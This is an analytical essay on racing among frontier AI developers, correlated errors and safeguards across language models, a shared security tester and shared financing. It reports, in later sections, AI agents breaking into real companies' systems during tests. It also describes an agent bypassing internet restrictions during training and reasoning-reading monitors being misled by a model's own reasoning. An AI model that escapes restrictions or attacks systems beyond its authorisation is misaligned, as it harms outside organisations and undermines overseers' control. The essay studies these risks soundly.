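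Suppose a safe model earns 1 per period for a developer that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the developer 10. There is a 10% chance that the models are unsafe, and because both developers use similar methods, either both models are safe or neither is. Testing for one period would show which. An early release therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.9 − 1.0). If both developers release early, they split the users and therefore the expected loss. The table shows a developer's expected earnings over the two periods.

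| Early developer's later share | If the rival waits | If the rival releases now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Release 0.395, wait 0.45 | Release 0.40, wait 0.405 | Both wait |
| 60% | Release 0.44, wait 0.45 | Release 0.40, wait 0.36 | Each does whatever it expects the other to do |
| 70% | Release 0.53, wait 0.45 | Release 0.40, wait 0.27 | Both release |

If a developer that releases early would keep 70% of the market, each developer releases its model whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

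If it would keep 60%, the developers could settle on both waiting, which earns each of them 0.45, or both releasing, which earns each 0.40. A developer that expects its rival to release does so too, because waiting would earn it only 0.36. Choi and colleagues attribute this version of the race to a "fear of missing out". An outsider would see two companies doing the same thing, each saying truthfully that it acted because of the other. They share the loss, as Keynes's bankers did, but they do so because they have split the customers, not because anyone forgives a mistake that two companies make.

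Similar technology makes racing more likely. A head start matters only if both models turn out to be safe, because otherwise at most one developer is left in the market. Both are safe 90% of the time if the models always share the same flaws, and 81% of the time if their flaws are unrelated. If an early developer would keep 62% of the market, the expected gain from a head start is 0.108 with shared flaws and 0.097 with unrelated ones. The expected loss from releasing early is 0.1, so only developers whose models share the same flaws would release early whatever their rival did. If LeCun is right that everyone is working on the same thing, that similarity could therefore make developers hurry more.

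Similar technology can also make developers delay release, because one developer's release also tests the other's model. Suppose testing catches only 80% of unsafe models, an unsafe release costs 12, and an early developer keeps 55% of the market. A developer earns about 0.20 if it releases alone and 0.23 if both wait. If its rival releases, it earns 0.41 by waiting to see the result and 0.30 by releasing too. So both wait and earn 0.47 together, although they would earn 0.60 together if at least one released early. These figures cover only the developers' profits. If the harm to everyone else is large enough, and the future counts about as much as the present, the public is better off when both wait.

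The model assumes only two developers, who are equally skilled and can't choose how much to spend on safety. It also assumes that a developer can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe AI model after one period, so it doesn't cover irreversible disasters.

### When a disaster would hit every player

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a disaster of that kind. Two players, which could be companies or countries, race to release artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do all the intellectual work that people do. The winner takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is out of control, both players suffer the same catastrophe, whoever released it.

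Suppose the prize is worth 100, releasing the system costs 10, and there is a 90% chance that it is safe. A player that releases first can expect 90 − 10, or 80, minus a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe. A player whose rival releases first gets none of the prize but still bears a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Releasing first | Rival releases first | Gain from being first |
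|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | 80 |

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison, so a player releases the system even when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region". The region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a player without a rival would demand a larger prize to accept a larger danger, while a player in a race would not.

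Losses that fund managers share likewise don't affect their rankings, but a manager who stays out of a bad bet at least protects his clients' money. In Tan's race, a player that refuses to take part still suffers the catastrophe, so it has even less to gain from caution than Tony Dye did.

The argument depends on the rival releasing its system even if the player holds back. If holding back meant that nobody released anything, waiting would be worth 0, and with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1,000, a player would rather wait than lose 20. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that finds this kind of stable restraint when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the reward for being first. Tan replies that their model describes players deciding whether to start racing, while his describes players who are already racing and expect their rivals to continue. Restraint therefore depends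 largely on whether rivals believe one another's promises to stop.

Players have even more reason to hurry if they think their rivals are less careful than they are. If a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, its gain from being first rises from 80 to 180 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and to 1,080 when the loss would be 10,000. The worse the catastrophe a player fears, the more reason it has to rush. Tan thinks that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all used this kind of reasoning to justify their companies' part in the race.

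Tan suggests two ways to stop the race. The players could split the prize equally, so that neither gains by going first, or a regulator could impose a penalty that only the releasing player pays, so that it doesn't cancel out. In the example, an unsafe release has a 10% chance of happening, so a penalty of more than 800 for one would outweigh the gain of 80. Without such changes, Tan predicts that a serious but limited accident would not slow the race, because it would only convince everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

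### How the two industries differ

A developer in a race gains by being first, so it would be glad to find that nobody had copied its idea yet, whereas a timid manager would worry about being punished for standing alone. Racing is a better explanation for developers' similar haste than for their similar methods, since a developer would win more easily with a better method that nobody else was using.

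| | Fund managers and bankers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Clients, employers, boards and supervisors | Investors, customers, governments and the researchers they hope to hire |
| What they see | Returns at regular intervals, but rarely the reasoning or the hidden risk | Products and test scores soon after each release, but little of the safeguards |
| Number of rivals | Often hundreds | About five near the front |
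| Founder control | Unusual at large banks, common at hedge funds | Strong at Meta and xAI, weaker at OpenAI |
| Reward for being first | Usually small, since others can buy the same assets | Possibly large, through user data, better tools and customers who don't switch |
| Does shared failure soften blame? | Probably for managers, less so for chief executives | Untested, and courts might blame every developer |

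The reputation argument depends on someone being able to dismiss the decision maker, so it is weak where a founder is in control. Nobody can fire Zuckerberg for an unconventional choice, yet he spent billions chasing his rivals' goal. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days. Founders still need investors and talented staff, however, and researchers can leave for a rival more easily than a bank's customers can move their mortgages. A founder might therefore copy his rivals to keep his staff, as Charles Prince said Citigroup had done.

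Leading AI developers also have few rivals, so one of them might change what the others do, whereas one fund among hundreds can't. A small group can more easily reach an agreement and notice when someone breaks it.

It isn't clear that developers could excuse a disaster by pointing to their rivals. Williams and colleagues can't imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also compare developers to asbestos mines that all exposed the same worker. Each mine could say that he would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold every mine liable. A developer that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed the safeguard because of a rival might be worse off legally than one that never noticed the danger.

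### Twelve September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk had both backed him by that evening (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that the four biggest developers set aside years of feuding in nine hours.

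One explanation is that each could say this only if the others did too. A chief executive who announces alone that his industry is moving too fast may frighten his investors and lose customers to competitors. If all of them say it, nobody looks weak. Altman's statement fits this account. In a post reproduced in Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), he wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, yet he endorsed the idea in those terms only after a competitor had. Musk's endorsement was three words long, so it carried little risk.

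But Amodei went first without knowing for certain that the others would follow. Hassabis had also taken a position on his own. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he wrote in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding, and proposed a body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk called that same month for developers to review one another's models before release.

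The other explanation is that all four were reacting to the same events. Amodei said that in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now thought the situation "totally different". OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet. Two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, had also resigned in the previous few weeks, warning about safety.

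The shared evidence explains why the four men held similar views by September, but not why they announced them on the same Saturday, because the attack had been public since July. They were answering Amodei's essay, which mostly drew on events they already knew about.

The release game offers a third explanation, which doesn't depend on timidity or new information. If an early developer would keep 60% of the market, both developers prefer to wait, but each will release if it expects the other to. A public promise can therefore change what both do by changing what they expect. Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and wanted developers and governments to coordinate. If an early developer would keep 70%, however, each developer would praise an agreement to wait and then break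 it, because releasing while the other waits earns 0.53 instead of 0.45. We can't distinguish the two cases from endorsements alone, so what the developers did next is better evidence.

### What followed, and who held back alone

Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, on much the same terms as employees, to examine models during training, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This access matters because a developer that can trust reports about its rival has less reason to hurry. Tan warns that the effect could reverse near the end of a race, since a player that learns its rival is about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Altman also told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public given everything happening with safety. Staying private spares the company quarterly comparison with listed rivals for now.

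The developers did not all slow down together. Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive's call. The launch doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company can release a model it has already trained and still slow its work on the next one.

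OpenAI went furthest. On 20 September one of its agents bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had also shelved a model planned for October. OpenAI made these decisions after its own incident and tests, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

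OpenAI had also slowed some of its own training before Amodei's essay. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced in August, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. So Altman hadn't waited for a competitor to call for a slowdown before slowing OpenAI's training, though he may have found it easier to call for a general slowdown after a competitor had.

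Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it hadn't yet established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. If Anthropic had only wanted to match its rivals, it could have used the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

These cases count against the strongest version of both theories, since a developer that feared standing alone, or one that cared only about being first, would not have stopped. They also suggest a gap in Tan's argument. OpenAI had to answer for the harm its agents did to another company, so part of the loss from the accident fell on the developer responsible. Like the penalty Tan recommends, that part doesn't cancel out. But the training pause announced in August lasted only two weeks, which is too short for a rival to gain much of a lead, so it was a much easier test than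 holding back alone for a year would be.

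## Could AI developers fail together?

AI developers could share a danger without copying one another, as the British pension funds did in 2022. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's release game, the two developers' models were either both safe or both unsafe, and researchers have begun to measure how close real models come to being safe or unsafe together.

### The same wrong answers

Models from different companies often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with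 13% by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their mistakes than inaccurate ones did, even when different companies had made them. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

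They also simulated how such overlap would affect job applicants. Each of 20 employers interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Each employer still interviewed a quarter of the applicants, but the employers rejected many of the same people, much as the shared bet made the twenty banks fail in the same year.

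*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models become more alike as they improve. Accurate models agree partly because they are both right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If two such models agree 91% of the time, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

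Those models came from a public leaderboard, and more capable ones have since been released. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival developers. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. At 92% accuracy, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs, but two of these models were both wrong on about 5%. So when one was wrong, another had about a 60% chance of being wrong too. By the standard formula, three judges with this correlation provide as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

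The pattern also appears in forecasting. When older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will all disagree with it and seem to make the same error. If 4% of the 400 pairs had the wrong answer marked as better and all three judges picked the right one, that would account for most of the 5% on which all three were marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random labelling mistakes barely changed the result for ten weaker judges, but such mistakes could matter more for judges that are rarely wrong.

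The objection has less force against *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked models for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as suspect, and removing those answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. If the 15 models had erred independently, combining their answers would have cut their bias nearly fourfold, but on one set of questions combining them didn't cut it at all. The models were small, though, so the audit doesn't settle the matter for the leading ones.

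A wrong answer on a test is also very different from a disaster. Like the banks Borio warned about, models that share few ordinary mistakes might still share a rare and serious one. It is also possible that models share many ordinary mistakes but no serious one. Attackers could make shared flaws more dangerous than shared test mistakes, because anyone who found a trick that worked on one model would have good reason to try it on the others the same day.

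### Safeguards with the same weakness

Developers stack several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous outputs. If they fail for unrelated reasons, 0.1% of those outputs get past all three. If they fail for the same reason, as many as 10% could, in which case the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Even partly shared weaknesses remove most of the benefit of using several safeguards. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about 5% of dangerous outputs get past them all, fifty times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. But replacing the third with a much worse one that misses 30% for unrelated reasons would cut the figure to 1.6%.

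Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended overlap in the ways they could fail. They listed seven conditions that might defeat them and judged which techniques each condition threatened.

Three of the techniques need few resources and fit easily into the way developers already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another uses an AI system's ratings instead. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, needs more resources. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.

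| Condition | Three cheap techniques | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay for the technique | Not a threat | Unclear | Not a threat |
| Abilities jump suddenly or far exceed people's | All three may fail | May fail | Not a threat |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | All three may fail | Not a threat | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Two may fail | May fail | Not a threat |
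| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | All three may fail | May fail | Not a threat |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | All three may fail | May fail | Not a threat |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All three may fail | May fail | May fail |

A developer that used all three cheap techniques would still lack reliable protection in five of the seven conditions. Using debate and representation engineering together would, in theory, leave only the last condition without it. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

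Dung and Mai found that the techniques sharing the fewest weak points with current methods have greater drawbacks for developers. One is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. The researchers expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, and doubt that private developers will accept that while they fear falling behind. If the researchers are right, competition could leave developers with the same weak points even if they don't copy one another, because each chooses the safeguards that slow it down least.

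Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. "May fail" covers anything from a remote chance to near certainty. Two techniques that may fail under the same condition might still miss different dangers when that condition arises, so the table probably overstates how often they would fail together.

Developers' safeguards become more closely linked when they use one model to check another, because the checker is more lenient towards errors it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark others' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice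 version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

### One tester for three rivals

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All three had used the same outside tester, an Israeli start-up called Irregular. It had about 45 employees and had raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

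Irregular tests how dangerous a model would be if misused by having it attack a made-up target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had also unknowingly given one fictional target the name of a real website. Some models then went after the real site. The company says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

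Anthropic described three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January, all in tests built by Irregular. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July. Meta acknowledged its own on 5 August and blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* in The Straits Times. The attack on Hugging Face came from a different OpenAI test (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*), so Irregular doesn't account for all of that summer's incidents.

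It is not clear how many developers the mistake affected. Martin (2026) asked in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* whether other clients had had the same problem, but a spokesperson wouldn't go into details. Irregular's later account mentions only "a few of our customers" and treats the disclosures as one underlying issue, not separate incidents. A critic named Woodward told The Record that a shared root cause is "not the same thing as a single incident". For shared exposure, the root cause matters more than the number of incidents. Rival companies had hired the same specialist, as pension trustees had hired the same few consultants, so the specialist's mistake became a mistake for all of them.

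But the break-ins didn't happen all at once. Anthropic's fourth case happened months before the disclosures, which came close together because developers had started looking. The harm was also limited. A shared tester would be more dangerous if it wrongly cleared a harmful model, because it might clear a rival's model for the same reason, and nobody would look for the mistake. Replacing Irregular would not have removed the risk either, since the British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

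Anthropic's investigation also found two layers of safeguards that failed for the same reason. Mythos 5 had kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later gave the record of the incident to new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the problem because the same reasoning misled them. Other safeguards would have stopped the incident, including filters that block cyberattacks, which didn't share this weakness but which Anthropic had switched off for the tests.

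### Shared money and the question of rescue

Developers also share suppliers and investors. In November 2025 Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The same month, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing over seven years from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

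A company that sells computing to two rivals has some protection if one beats the other, because the winner will need more computers, but none if customers spend less on AI than everyone expected. Suppose a data centre cost 100 and lenders put up 80. If one tenant fails, its rival may take over the space, and the lenders lose nothing. If both tenants cut back and the building's value falls by 30%, the lenders lose 10. The lenders' margin of 20 may be enough to cover one developer's mistakes but not a mistake that all of them made, just as bankers' customary margins were too small in 1931.

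This raised the question of whether the government would step in. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop" could make data centres easier to finance. After an outcry she said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one, and Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that America had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

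Sacks was describing the failure of a single developer, but the too-many-to-fail model predicts a rescue when its rivals have failed too. His promise is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if all five developers, their lenders and their suppliers were in trouble.

Even so, the hope of rescue probably has little influence on how developers build their models. A government that considered AI vital to national security might save even a single developer, and then, as with the German bank IKB, developers would not need to be alike to expect help. A developer that outlived its rivals could also gain their customers, researchers and computers, which is a large reward for being different. Friar's remark was about the cost of borrowing, and expected help seems more likely to affect how much developers spend than which methods they choose.

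The argument doesn't carry over well from financial collapse to accidents, either. If every developer's models did serious harm at once, a government would have more reason to shut the models down than to pay to keep them running.

### Reasons to have things in common

Developers may use the same methods because those methods work best, and using worse ones carries its own risks. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, freely available models to a panel of six leading ones, which roughly doubled the panel's independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 93.3% of the time on their own. A developer that gave up a good method for variety could become more likely to fail overall, even if it became less likely to fail at the same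 time as its rivals.

Variety did help on a harder set of 300 pairs, taken from a dataset used to train models to be safe. The three leading models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was slightly worse, at 68%, while the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time. Variety seems to help more when the best method isn't much better than the others, as was the case on these safety questions.

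A shared tester can also pass on a warning. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By the end of the month, Anthropic had reported three incidents from 141,006 test runs and urged other developers to do similar reviews, and Irregular had disabled the faulty test and alerted OpenAI. A specialist that runs tests for several developers also encounters rare problems sooner than each client would alone. If a problem occurs once in 20,000 simulations, a developer that runs 5,000 has a 22% chance of encountering it, whereas a tester that runs 100,000 for all its clients has a 99% chance. But a tester may not notice a problem when it occurs. Irregular's January incident went undiscovered until August.

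This kind of learning requires a first failure small enough to learn from. It is a good reply to worries about faulty tests and ordinary accidents, but it does little to answer worries about a disaster like the one in Tan's race, which nobody would be able to study.

The models also behaved differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. If models from one company can differ this much, a flaw in one developer's model needn't be equally serious in a rival's. But 30% is still high, and if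 rivals' models had similar rates, most of them would eventually take a severely harmful action in the same faulty test.

### Measuring the overlap

Outsiders can already measure some of the overlap between models without developers' help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then looked at the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. They adjusted for how often the other models chose each wrong answer, which partly corrects for faulty or misleading questions. Pairs with the most different writing patterns scored 0.086 for shared mistakes, about half the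 0.167 of the most similar pairs. The association was modest but appeared on all ten tests.

Developers could make such comparisons much more accurate by publishing their models' answers to each test question, as Goel and colleagues ask, and not just the overall score. They could also say whether they trained on another company's outputs, which might explain cases like the two models that shared 99.87% of their errors.

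Outsiders know far less about safeguards and testers. To find out how far developers depend on the same testers, they would need a list of who had tested each model and with which scenarios. If someone then found a mistake in one model's testing, outsiders could use the list to see which other developers were exposed. To assess shared financial risk, they would need to know each developer's commitments to buy computing and who had lent against them.

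Safeguards are the hardest to compare because overall scores don't show whether two safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose two developers each try the same 10,000 attacks on their own models, and each stops 99% of them, missing 100. If the misses were unrelated, about one attack would defeat both safeguards, but if the safeguards had the same weakness, all 100 could. Both developers would report 99% in either case. Publishing the lists of successful attacks would help attackers, so the developers would have to give their lists to a body they both trusted, which could publish only the number of attacks that appeared on both.
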